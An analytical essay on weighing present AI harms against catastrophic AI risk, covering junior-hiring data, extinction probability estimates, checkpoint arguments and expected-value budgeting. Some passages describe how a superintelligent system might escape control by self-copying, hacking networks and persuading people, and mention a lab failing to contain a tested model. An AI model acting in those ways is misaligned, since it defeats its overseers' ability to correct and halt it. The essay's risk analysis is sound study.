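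The authors say their results are descriptive and don't estimate what AI caused, and they report several reasons for doubt. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths is about 18 percentage points, but it halves once they account for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation. That adjustment may remove some of AI's real effect, since models are good at the formal knowledge that colleges teach. For 2022 to 2024, a large Census Bureau survey shows a gap of only 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll data, though the two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services.

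Remote work is the main rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. It makes juniors harder to train and supervise, and it spread through many of the same occupations as AI. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries. High exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work, taken separately, each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When the two were estimated together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

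Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as they could with their own data, and AI exposure still predicted a decline. They suspect the difference comes from the data sets. The evidence on timing is also inconclusive. The Harvard economist David Deming said in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. In the Census Bureau paper *You’re (not) Hired* (2026), Tucker found a drop in hiring consistent with an immediate effect of ChatGPT, as well as some shifts that began around the pandemic.

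Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a monthly government household survey to look for harm in unemployment rates and found no spike in June, July and August 2026. Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;* gives that summer's rate for graduates aged 22 to 25 as 7.3 percent, and TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* gives a range of 6.3 to 7.8 percent for earlier summers since 2022. Fairlie and Wu also found no significant rise when they included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

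Both findings could be true. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer and now works in a shop is counted neither in the exposed occupation nor among the unemployed. The household survey is also small enough to miss a modest effect.

The 19 percent gap is best treated as a total that includes an unknown AI share, which could be most of it or very little. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) quotes the European Central Bank's conclusion that existing evidence "does not yet allow this pattern to be attributed" specifically to generative AI or remote work. How much of the loss is preventable depends on the cause, because better supervision of remote juniors would help if remote work is to blame but would do much less if AI is doing their tasks.

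Some databases don't reflect this uncertainty. In July 2025 an OECD monitor's *AI Automation Shrinks Entry-Level Job Market for US College Graduates* (2025) classified the decline in entry-level jobs as an AI "incident", on the ground that AI directly led to unemployment. An entry in such a database shows that somebody documented a claim, but not that the harm is large, since one entry may cover a single fake video and another a national labour market.

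### Ranking harms that have no price

Economists can add up the wages a victim of a sexual deepfake may lose and the therapy she or he may pay for, but that total leaves out the humiliation, which would be most of the victim's complaint. The loss of political voice is even harder to value in money. If a fabricated recording persuades people not to vote, they lose no money, and they cannot get back their say in that election.

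Leaving these harms out of a spreadsheet amounts to valuing them at zero. An adviser can instead describe each one by how many people it affects, how badly, and whether anyone can undo it. The adviser can then rank some harms without pricing them. If one harm is worse than another on all three counts, and a policy could prevent as large a share of it for the same money, the worse harm should come first.

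Where the comparisons conflict, a break-even question helps. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that the same grant could prevent either $50 million in fraud or the circulation of fake sexual videos of 500 people. The committee only has to decide whether protecting one person from this is worth more or less than preventing $100,000 in fraud. Most members could probably answer that without putting an exact dollar value on a person's dignity.

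Müller and Spielkamp, who start from rights, would object to trading present harms against catastrophic risk. An adviser who agrees with them can set aside a minimum budget for addressing rights violations and apply the break-even question only to the rest. The size of that minimum is a political choice that better estimates of losses won't settle.

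## Deciding how much weight a probability of catastrophe can carry

To weigh present harms against a catastrophe, an adviser needs some view of how likely the catastrophe is. Some people who want to discount it argue that the risk is low. Others argue that nobody can know how large the risk is, so policy should not rely on any estimate of it. People often make both arguments at once, even though nobody can be confident that the probability is low if it can't be estimated.

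### The case that extinction is improbable

In their Noema essay, Richards and his co-authors write that species have wiped out others by competing with them for resources, hunting them or altering their environment. They argue that AI, as it stands, cannot do any of these to people. It doesn't compete for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and networks. It has no body to hunt with, and it can't alter the environment by itself, because people decide how many data centres to build.

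Richards and his co-authors mainly argue that if a machine killed everyone, it would also stop the mines, ships, power stations and chip factories that keep it running. A superintelligent system, meaning one better than people at almost any cognitive task, would presumably see this and try to preserve humanity, unless the whole supply chain ran without people. They expect robotics to advance much more slowly than software, so they think full automation is a long way off. They call each large step towards it a checkpoint, at which people could notice the danger and stop. Putting an AI system in charge of weapons of mass destruction would be another checkpoint.

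A machine that depends on human labor has a reason to keep some people alive and working, but not necessarily to leave them in charge, and it loses that reason once automation is complete. This dependence also doesn't protect against misuse, because an engineered pathogen would kill people even if machines still needed them to run the power stations.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that most of the checkpoints would work. They argue that a superintelligent system could make money on financial markets, break into military networks, copy itself to many places and talk people into helping it. They find it more promising to stop before anyone builds such a system, but that requires developers to recognize the danger and agree to halt. New models have shown abilities that their makers did not predict, and tools for inspecting a model's inner workings can produce plausible but misleading explanations.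 No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the 2023 letter proposed.

Part of this objection follows from the paper's definition of superintelligence as an intellect far beyond people's in virtually every domain, including planning and persuasion. Such a system would naturally get past human guards, but whether anyone will build one is a separate question. Checkpoints reduce the risk only if somebody is watching them, so a government that uses the checkpoint argument to set budgets can't cite it as a reason to stop paying the people who watch.

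Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to spread through important work slowly enough for ordinary safety engineering to keep up. Companies can audit a system before they use it, install circuit breakers that halt it at a set threshold, and give it access only to what its task requires. They expect market pressure to bring about much of this control, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

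Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence includes driverless cars. Waymo deployed cautiously and leads the industry, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its driverless car unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. They believe that differences in safety partly explain these results. However, a crash is easy to trace to the company that made the car, and they concede that the pattern did not hold for social media because its harms are hard to attribute to a product. They also leave military AI out of their analysis.

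The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, thinks this leaves out too much. Its paper *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the military is central to any arms race, and that the boldest users set the pace of adoption while the most careful lag. Hospitals may be slow to buy complex prediction software, but in a study the paper cites, 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions.

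The argument from improbability is strongest against the scenario in which a machine turns on people within a few years and kills all of them, because so many things would have to go right for the machine.

### The case that nobody knows the number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction estimates are too poorly grounded to use in policy, whatever their size. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

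A forecaster can reason from past cases, as a car insurer does with the accident records of similar drivers. Analysts have tried to find cases similar to human extinction caused by AI, including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these cases shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

The forecaster can also calculate from a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have seen thousands of small impacts, and the relation between size and frequency lets them extrapolate to large ones. They can then use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to help estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some researchers have tried to estimate how much computing a human-level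 system would need by assuming it needs about as much as a brain. Even if they are right, their estimate doesn't cover whether people would lose control of such a system.

That leaves personal judgment, on which all the published figures rest.

| Who | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, late 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 3 percent; middle half from 0.25 to 12 percent |
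| Superforecasters, late 2022 | The same | Median 0.38 percent; three-quarters at or below 1 percent |
| Alex Bates | Catastrophe from out-of-control AI | About 1.6 percent |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI wiping out humanity within a decade | More than 10 percent |
| Lina Khan, as chair of the FTC | Her "p(doom)", or probability of AI doom, with no fixed event or date | 15 percent |

The two groups at the top took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters are people with strong forecasting records on other questions, mostly geopolitical. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another and were paid if they succeeded, but few changed their minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Both sets of figures are old, since the participants gave these answers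 before GPT-4 came out.

If they had to choose, Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters, because trained forecasters have beaten subject experts in earlier research. They are harsher about the research group AI Impacts. Critics have faulted its survey of AI researchers for non-response bias. People who worry about AI may be more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it, and a larger sample doesn't correct for that.

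How an analyst combines experts' estimates can matter as much as the estimates themselves. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, Bates argues that averages mislead when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Suppose nine experts put the risk at 0.01 percent and one puts it at 10 percent. The median is 0.01 percent, but the mean is about 1 percent, a hundred times higher. Bates prefers to stress that the risk is more likely than not below 3 percent. That describes the typical case, but an adviser who trusts all ten experts equally should base a decision on the mean, because the one high estimate might be right.

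### Can a track record help?

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to question whether superforecasters' track records show whom to believe about rare events. One forecaster, F, always gives an event's true probability. Another, G, does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree about only one event in a hundred, and by no more than one percentage point.

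Researchers often grade forecasts with the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. On this score, F's average lead over G is roughly the square of 0.01, or 0.0001, while luck gives individual scores a variance of about 0.1. Each forecaster would need to make around a hundred million forecasts before the lead could be reliably distinguished from luck. With the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome, each would need around a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks.

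That is too strong, because their totals assume that F and G forecast different events. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and F would have a 95 percent chance of finishing ahead on the logarithmic score after about 100,000 questions. If every question concerns an event with a probability below 1 percent, about 1,000 would be enough. A determined researcher could therefore find out who exaggerates rare risks in general. It would still be unclear whether skill at predicting rare floods or bank failures carries over to predicting human extinction from AI, and this objection is much harder to answer.

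Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring also favors high estimates, because a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens incurs an infinite penalty, while the penalty for overestimating a rare event is very small. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons why forecasters might guess too low. In their view, the high estimates need defending because campaigners are using them to justify restrictions.

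This rests on the principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If officials ban the open release of AI models, the companies and researchers who lose by the ban are entitled to an explanation, and a forecaster's estimate of a 3 percent chance of catastrophe is a poor one.

### Does not knowing make it zero?

The philosopher Huw Price, who co-wrote the 2023 reply to *Nature*, accepts that probabilities in such cases are imprecise and contested, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) uses the space shuttle to support that reply's principle about grave risks. NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman it was about 1 in 100. The engineers who warned against the *Challenger* launch in 1986 had no large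 trials to cite either, but their managers overruled them, and seven people died as a result.

Price suggests the accident rate of commercial flying, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. The superforecasters' median estimate is some 38,000 times higher. A risk per flight and a risk over most of a century are not really comparable, but the gap is so large that the superforecasters' estimate is hardly a reason to ignore the subject.

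If tiny probabilities count when the harm is huge, it could seem that anyone can demand action by describing a terrible enough disaster. Richards and his co-authors compare this to Pascal's wager, which holds that any chance of eternal damnation justifies belief in God. They suspect that most AI researchers reject the wager in practice, since those researchers don't want to outlaw AI chips or bomb data centres. That is weak evidence of what researchers believe, because someone could put the risk at 5 percent and still think that bombing data centres would make matters worse. Price answers that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor reject those same estimates. Price would do better to rely on his advice to listen to experts with relevant knowledge, several of whom can describe how a disaster might happen.

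Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible, though they don't say it is zero. A reader commenting on their essay asks whether such policies should also work if the risk is high, and points out that uncertainty affects both sides' arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor say restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk, but they have no better statistics for that claim than their opponents have for theirs.

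Their use of "speculative" is also easy to misread. As AI Futures Project quotes them, a risk is speculative if we don't know whether its true value is zero and further research could tell us. Their example is a possible collision with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers could confirm or rule out by observing it for longer. That is a reason to fund more observation. On this definition, calling human extinction from AI speculative strengthens the case for research and weakens the case for costly restrictions.

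AI Futures Project points to early 2020, when some commentators thought a Covid-19 pandemic was too speculative to prepare for because it required assumptions that nobody had yet proved. The example shows the danger of treating a lack of proof as evidence of safety. One example doesn't show how often such fears come true, though, and the group also mentions the Halley's Comet scare of 1910, which proved unfounded.

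Price puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss catastrophe, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who would restrict AI because of it. They are mostly talking about different decisions. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who notes that an emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court tries above all not to convict the innocent. Studying a possible catastrophe resembles admitting a patient for tests, because a false alarm wastes some money. Banning a technology is closer to a conviction. An official can reasonably approve a study on little evidence but require a great deal before imposing a ban.

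### Holding job forecasts to the same standard

AI Futures Project complains that critics of extinction estimates relax their standards when they turn to present harms. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, worry that AI will erode social trust, but nobody has a precise model of that either, and AI might even improve trust.

The complaint is fair about social trust but less fair about jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor openly accept a lower standard for economic forecasts because, they argue, preparing for disruption restricts people's freedom less than halting a technology does. They are also sceptical of alarming job forecasts. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call Dario Amodei's prediction of an imminent white-collar "bloodbath" unlikely to come true.

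Job forecasts are easier to check than extinction forecasts. Economists can compare them with earlier waves of automation, and their outcomes are known within a few years, so a forecaster can build a track record. But they can be just as badly defined. Forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance that machines will match human intelligence before 2040 at 96 percent. The question defined a match as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the forecast but think it means little for policy, since exam results don't even predict whether AI will replace workers.

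A reported loss, such as the $893 million in AI-related fraud complaints, is a measurement rather than a forecast. The fall in junior hiring is also a measurement, but a claim that AI will eliminate a third of office jobs would be a forecast. An adviser who accepts that claim because of a survey of executives cannot consistently reject an extinction estimate merely because it came from a survey.

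### What should change a reader's mind in 2026

Slow effects on the economy should make a reader doubt predictions of sudden mass unemployment, but they should hardly affect anyone's view of misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organization to adopt AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's later essay makes this distinction. It says that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be "at real risk" from AI-assisted attacks. Readers should take large-scale misuse more seriously because this warning comes from two of the best-known sceptics, who propose stronger defences rather than limits on AI companies.

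OpenAI's failure to contain a model it was testing this summer counts against the view that ordinary precautions already keep AI agents under control. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, since the machines involved still needed people to run them. The warnings from Coxon and Hubinger should not, by themselves, change a reader's estimate of the risk much. Laboratory staff may have seen things that outsiders haven't, but readers can learn from this only if the staff describe what they saw.

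*AI is not normal technology*, a critique of the 2025 essay, argues that two of the essay's predictions, about AI's skill at forecasting and at persuasion, have already failed or soon will. The prediction about persuasion matters more here because most checkpoints depend on a person refusing a request, such as one for access to a weapons system, and they offer less protection if AI is better than trained people at changing minds. Evidence that it is would make a takeover somewhat more plausible, but wouldn't show that any system would attempt one.

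Richards and his co-authors also list developments to watch for. If a mine, a chip factory and a power station all ran for a year without staff, that would remove much of the reassurance they offer. But if a laboratory dropped a profitable project because it found a dangerous ability, that would be evidence that people do use checkpoints.

### Using a range from 0.01 to 10 percent

An adviser who reads all these estimates might end up with a range from 0.01 to 10 percent. The middle of that range is about 5 percent on an ordinary scale and about 0.3 percent on a logarithmic one. Choosing between the two would decide the policy without any discussion.

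It works better to keep the range and test each proposal at both ends. Suppose a committee is considering three measures:

- Companies that make synthetic DNA would have to screen orders for dangerous sequences. This helps against attackers who don't use AI, so it may be worth its cost even at 0.01 percent, and the committee needn't settle the dispute about AI before adopting it.
- A small public team would test new models and collect reports of serious incidents. It would cost little, the legislature could close it later, and its findings could narrow the range.
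- Every new model would need a government licence before release. If this is worth its cost only near 10 percent, its supporters should have to explain why the true figure is near the top. They should describe how the disaster would happen, say which observations support that account, and set a date for reviewing the law.

The same test should apply to inaction. A ban on regulating the most capable models might look harmless if the probability of catastrophe is 0.01 percent, but reckless if it is 10 percent. Calculating the break-even probability, above which a measure is worth adopting, also requires figures for its costs and effects.

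The adviser also has to ask what each measure would change, since even a reliable estimate of the overall risk wouldn't show that. Another comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explains why this is difficult for AI. Analysts can tell from an asteroid's path what will happen if nobody acts. But AI companies try to make their products controllable as part of ordinary business, so nobody can say exactly what "no action" would look like. Two forecasters may give different numbers only because one assumes governments will respond and the other doesn't.

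A probability of catastrophe probably plays no part in a memo's argument if it has no event or date attached, or if the memo doesn't estimate what the proposed policy would achieve. It is also suspicious if nobody can say what would raise or lower it. The quickest check is to divide the figure by ten and see whether any recommendation changes. Khan described her 15 percent estimate as the view of a techno-optimist, which bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times smaller.

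## Comparing the expected value of spending on each

Even a 5 percent risk of catastrophe is no reason to fund a project that does nothing about it, while a 0.01 percent risk may justify a cheap project that removes much of it. Economists compare such options by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Here the comparison takes two lines:

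> Benefit of catastrophe work = probability × relative reduction × loss
>
> Benefit of present-harm work = yearly harm × share prevented × years

The probability is the chance that the catastrophe happens within a stated period if the committee does nothing. The relative reduction is the fraction of that chance that the money removes. If a grant cut the risk from 5 percent to 4 percent, the relative reduction would be 20 percent and the absolute reduction one percentage point. The loss is the value of everything the catastrophe would destroy. Yearly harm is the damage that would occur each year without the programme. The share prevented is the fraction of that damage the programme stops, and the years are how long the programme keeps working.

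The expected benefits of both programmes must be in the same unit, such as dollars or lives. If the programmes differ in cost, the committee should also divide each programme's benefit by its cost.

### A break-even example

Suppose a $100 million programme prevented just over 1 percent of cyber-enabled fraud for five years. Reported losses from such fraud are about $17.7 billion a year, so the programme would avert about $1 billion in losses over that period. The success rate and the duration are assumptions.

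The committee could instead spend the $100 million on preventing an AI catastrophe that would kill all 340 million Americans. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, based on what people will pay for small improvements in safety. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate the catastrophe would cost $3.4 quadrillion.

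The catastrophe work matches the fraud programme if it lowers the absolute risk by about 3 in 10 million, which is $1 billion divided by $3.4 quadrillion. The relative reduction this requires depends on the initial risk.

| Assumed probability of catastrophe | Relative reduction needed to match the fraud programme |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.0003 percent |
| 5 percent | 0.0006 percent |
| 1 percent | 0.003 percent |
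| 0.01 percent | 0.3 percent |

Nobody could pay the $3.4 quadrillion, which is more than a hundred times what the United States produces in a year. But the example only requires people to value a very small change in risk. Lowering everyone's chance of death by 3 in 10 million is worth about $3 per person at the rate agencies apply to safer roads.

The loss includes only Americans alive today, so rejecting longtermism is not enough to dismiss catastrophe work. Adding the rest of the world or future generations would make the required reduction smaller. However, if the grant pays for reports that nobody reads, it doesn't reduce the risk and has no benefit, however large the loss. A supporter of catastrophe work has to show that the money would achieve at least the required reduction.

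### What economists have calculated

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from similar figures. People who value their lives at $10 million would each pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5 percent of GDP a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, though he concedes there is little sense that this was the right amount.

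He then models how much spending would be worthwhile if money could remove only part of the risk. In his baseline case, the risk of extinction is 1 percent and comes once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He gives future generations no value.

| Case | Best spending in the model, as a share of GDP each year |
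|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 percent |
| Risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 percent |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 percent |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5 percent |
| Risk of 0.1 percent | Nothing |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. In 33.1 percent of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

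The baseline result is hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of life. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years costs each person roughly $134,000. That spending lowers the risk of death from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model in the March 2025 draft appears to compare ten years of spending with one year of lost consumption. If the cost is counted in all ten years, the first dollar spent returns about 40 cents in benefits, and the best budget is zero. The first dollar would break even only if the risk were about 2.5 percent or the spending were more effective. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still says that most scenarios justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year.

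This problem doesn't affect his first calculation, of what people would pay to remove the risk entirely. The weak point is how much spending can reduce the risk, for which he assumes a wide range of values. He told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) calculates that even at a risk of about 1 percent, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid AI doom. But it doesn't address how effective the spending would be, because it assumes that this payment makes a good outcome certain, which no real grant could do. The figure is an estimate of what complete safety would be worth and can't serve as a budget.

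In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate that the US government could fund a specific list of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters for a decade for less than $400 billion. They assume these measures would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the measures would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.

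At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit comes later than the cost, it is discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, which reduces it to $646 billion. About $517 billion of that would go to Americans already alive. With less cautious assumptions, including a reduction of 0.5 points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

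Shulman and Thornley argue only that the 0.1-point reduction is plausible. They ask readers to imagine many versions of our world that differ in whatever we are uncertain about, and claim that the measures would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. They consider this a low bar. The plan would still break even with a true reduction of about 0.06 points.

The plan also has little to do with AI. More than nine-tenths of the costs that Shulman and Thornley itemize are for preventing pandemics, and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. They argue that reducing the risk of another Covid-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, would alone justify the pandemic measures. Someone who considers AI extinction far-fetched could therefore support most of the plan. By Shulman and Thornley's method, the $10 billion for AI would have to reduce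 the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000 to break even.

"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" argues that future generations should have little role in government policy. If governments counted the loss of countless possible lives in full, they would have to cut pensions and medical care for minute reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that.

### When future generations count

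Many philosophers do count future people. Nick Bostrom calculated that if Earth could support another 10 million billion lives, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that figures like this are inflated.

Bostrom's total assumes that humanity lasts a billion years, which means surviving ten million centuries. For even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century would have to be below about two in a million. Many people who share Bostrom's concern put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent. A grant made today might reduce the dangers of this century or the next, but it can do little about those a thousand centuries away.

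Thorstad also objects that people saved by one programme may die in another disaster. A published estimate put the cost of a $250 billion biosecurity programme at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. He recalculates it assuming that the total risk from all sources is 20 percent a century and that the programme helps only in this century. The cost then rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, which he compares with about $100 for the best global health charities. But the result depends heavily on the inputs. With a total risk of 1 percent and a higher estimate of the biological threat, the programme costs $13 to $50 per year of life saved, less than the charities.

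His remaining objection is that there may not be that many future people. If fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, demographers project only another 20 to 30 billion people, even if no catastrophe occurs.

Thorstad develops the point about other dangers in *High risk, low reward*, using a model in which every century of human life has the same value and the same risk of extinction. At a risk of 20 percent, the expected future is worth four centuries. Removing a tenth of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it from 80 to 82 percent, which adds a tenth of a century. At a risk of 2 percent, the expected future is worth 49 centuries, but removing a tenth of the risk raises the chance of survival only from 98 to 98.2 percent, which also adds a tenth of a century. The gains are equal because a grant can remove more risk when the risk is higher, but the future it protects is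 worth proportionally less.

They stop cancelling if the risk is high now but will fall very low once humanity learns to manage its new technologies, because surviving this century could then secure a very long future. Thorstad considers the claim that risk will fall this way poorly supported. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. A committee that accepts even a modest chance that the risk will fall has to restore much of the value that Thorstad removed.

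None of these corrections changes the break-even example, since it gives no value to future generations. Thorstad's comparison with health charities is harder to answer. He cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets saves a life from malaria, so $100 million would save 20,000 lives. To save as many in expectation among 8 billion people, catastrophe work would have to reduce the risk by 2.5 in a million, more than eight times the reduction it needs to match the fraud programme. A private foundation can choose to buy bed nets instead, though a legislature's AI committee can't.

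### Tiny chances of an enormous benefit

Lowering the risk by 3 in 10 million would save about 100 American lives in expectation. A road-safety programme with the same expected value would almost certainly save roughly 100 people, while the catastrophe programme would almost certainly save nobody but have a tiny chance of saving everyone. Many people see the equal expected values of these programmes as a reason to distrust expected value.

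Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the alternatives are also unattractive. They imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years with a 99.9 percent chance of working. Then he offers 100 years, with the chance of success reduced by another 0.1 percent, and so on. Each trade looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 trades the ticket has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working, and its owner dies that night.

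Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for comparing risky options must have at least one of three flaws. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure good for a tiny chance of a large enough prize. A timid theory sometimes refuses to accept slightly worse odds for a bigger prize, however much bigger the prize is. The third flaw is denying that if one option is better than a second, and the second better than a third, then the first is better than the third. Beckstead and Thomas also argue that a person who is unsure which theory is right, and weighs the theories by expected utility, must act recklessly if they give a reckless theory any credence at all.

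Even a 0.01 percent chance of AI catastrophe is far larger than the chance of winning with the devil's last ticket. Any one grant's chance of preventing the catastrophe is very small, but that depends on how finely funders divide the spending. If 1,000 grants each lowered the risk by 3 in 10 million, together they would save about 100,000 American lives in expectation. If every committee ignored chances below one in a million, each would reject its own grant, even if all of them wanted the combined result.

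The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues in an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, that discounting small probabilities wouldn't defeat the case for reducing existential risk. She adds that one method of discounting, which ignores the very best and very worst outcomes, would lead people to pay for things they could have kept for free. A committee may still reject a grant because the figure of 3 in 10 million is a guess, but that objection is about poor evidence and would apply equally to a guess of 3 in 10.

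### Work that backfires or runs out of good projects

The relative reduction can also be negative, since researchers who publish tests for dangerous abilities, for example, may show attackers what to try. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to backfire, and Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about the likely effects of measures against nuclear war. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes research in which faster technological development can reduce existential risk because safety arrives sooner. If that is right, a campaign to slow AI down could do harm.

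Suppose a grant has a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by one in a million and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. A committee that ignored the possible harm would expect a reduction of 6 in 10 million, twice what the grant needs to match the fraud programme. With the harm included, the expected reduction is only 2 in 10 million, so the fraud programme is better. Programmes against present harms can backfire too, but officials usually find out within a few years and can stop them. The chance of backfiring is a good reason to start with catastrophe projects that are unlikely to make things worse, such as securing the computers on which laboratories test their models.

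Both kinds of work also have diminishing returns. Once a fraud agency has blocked the most common scams, it has to pursue rarer ones, so another dollar achieves less than the average dollar already spent. Jones builds diminishing returns into his model of catastrophe spending, in which spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable risk and spending a second year's GDP removes half of what is left.

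But his curve is almost straight at the start, so the first $100 million does barely more good than any other $100 million in the first trillion. On his baseline assumptions, the first $100 million removes about 0.00012 percent of the risk. That is only a fifth of the reduction catastrophe work needs to match the fraud programme if the probability of catastrophe is 5 percent, and about 1/2,500 of it if the probability is 0.01 percent.

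A supporter can reply that the first projects in a small field should be much better than this. That seems likely, since a few people who found a serious flaw in a widely used model could achieve more than a new institute. The supporter still has to argue that the particular project would work, because the size of the possible loss isn't evidence that it would.

### Effects that nobody can measure

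A fraud agency can compare losses at banks that joined its programme with losses at banks that didn't. A funder of catastrophe work can't observe a disaster it prevented, or tell whether the disaster would have happened without its work. Measuring results lets the agency improve its programme and close the parts that fail, which is an advantage of work on present harms.

A committee that picks the proposals with the highest estimated benefits will tend to pick ones whose benefits were overestimated. This problem is worst where estimates are hardest to check. The committee should therefore mark down estimates that have little evidence behind them, which would greatly reduce most estimates for catastrophe work.

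But they shouldn't all drop to zero. A committee that gave no value to unmeasured effects would also have to ignore the humiliation of people in sexual deepfakes. Instead, a committee can ask for results that somebody can check along the way, such as whether a laboratory fixed the flaws that testers found, or whether DNA companies caught the dangerous orders that inspectors placed as a test. It can also ask independent reviewers to estimate the reduction in risk before they see the applicant's own figure.

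### Splitting a budget when the inputs differ a thousandfold

An adviser who puts the probability of catastrophe between 0.01 and 10 percent is accepting a thousandfold range. Uncertainty about what the money achieves makes the range of benefits far wider. The table gives the value of a $100 million programme if the loss is $3.4 quadrillion. All its inputs are assumptions.

| Share of the risk that the programme removes | Benefit if the probability is 0.01 percent | Benefit if the probability is 10 percent |
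|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 percent | $340,000 | $340 million |
| 0.01 percent | $34 million | $34 billion |
| 1 percent | $3.4 billion | $3.4 trillion |

Catastrophe work has a higher expected benefit than the fraud programme's $1 billion in half of these cases and a lower one in the other half. Averaging the two probabilities wouldn't help much, because the higher one would dominate the average, and one member with a very high estimate could determine how the whole budget is spent.

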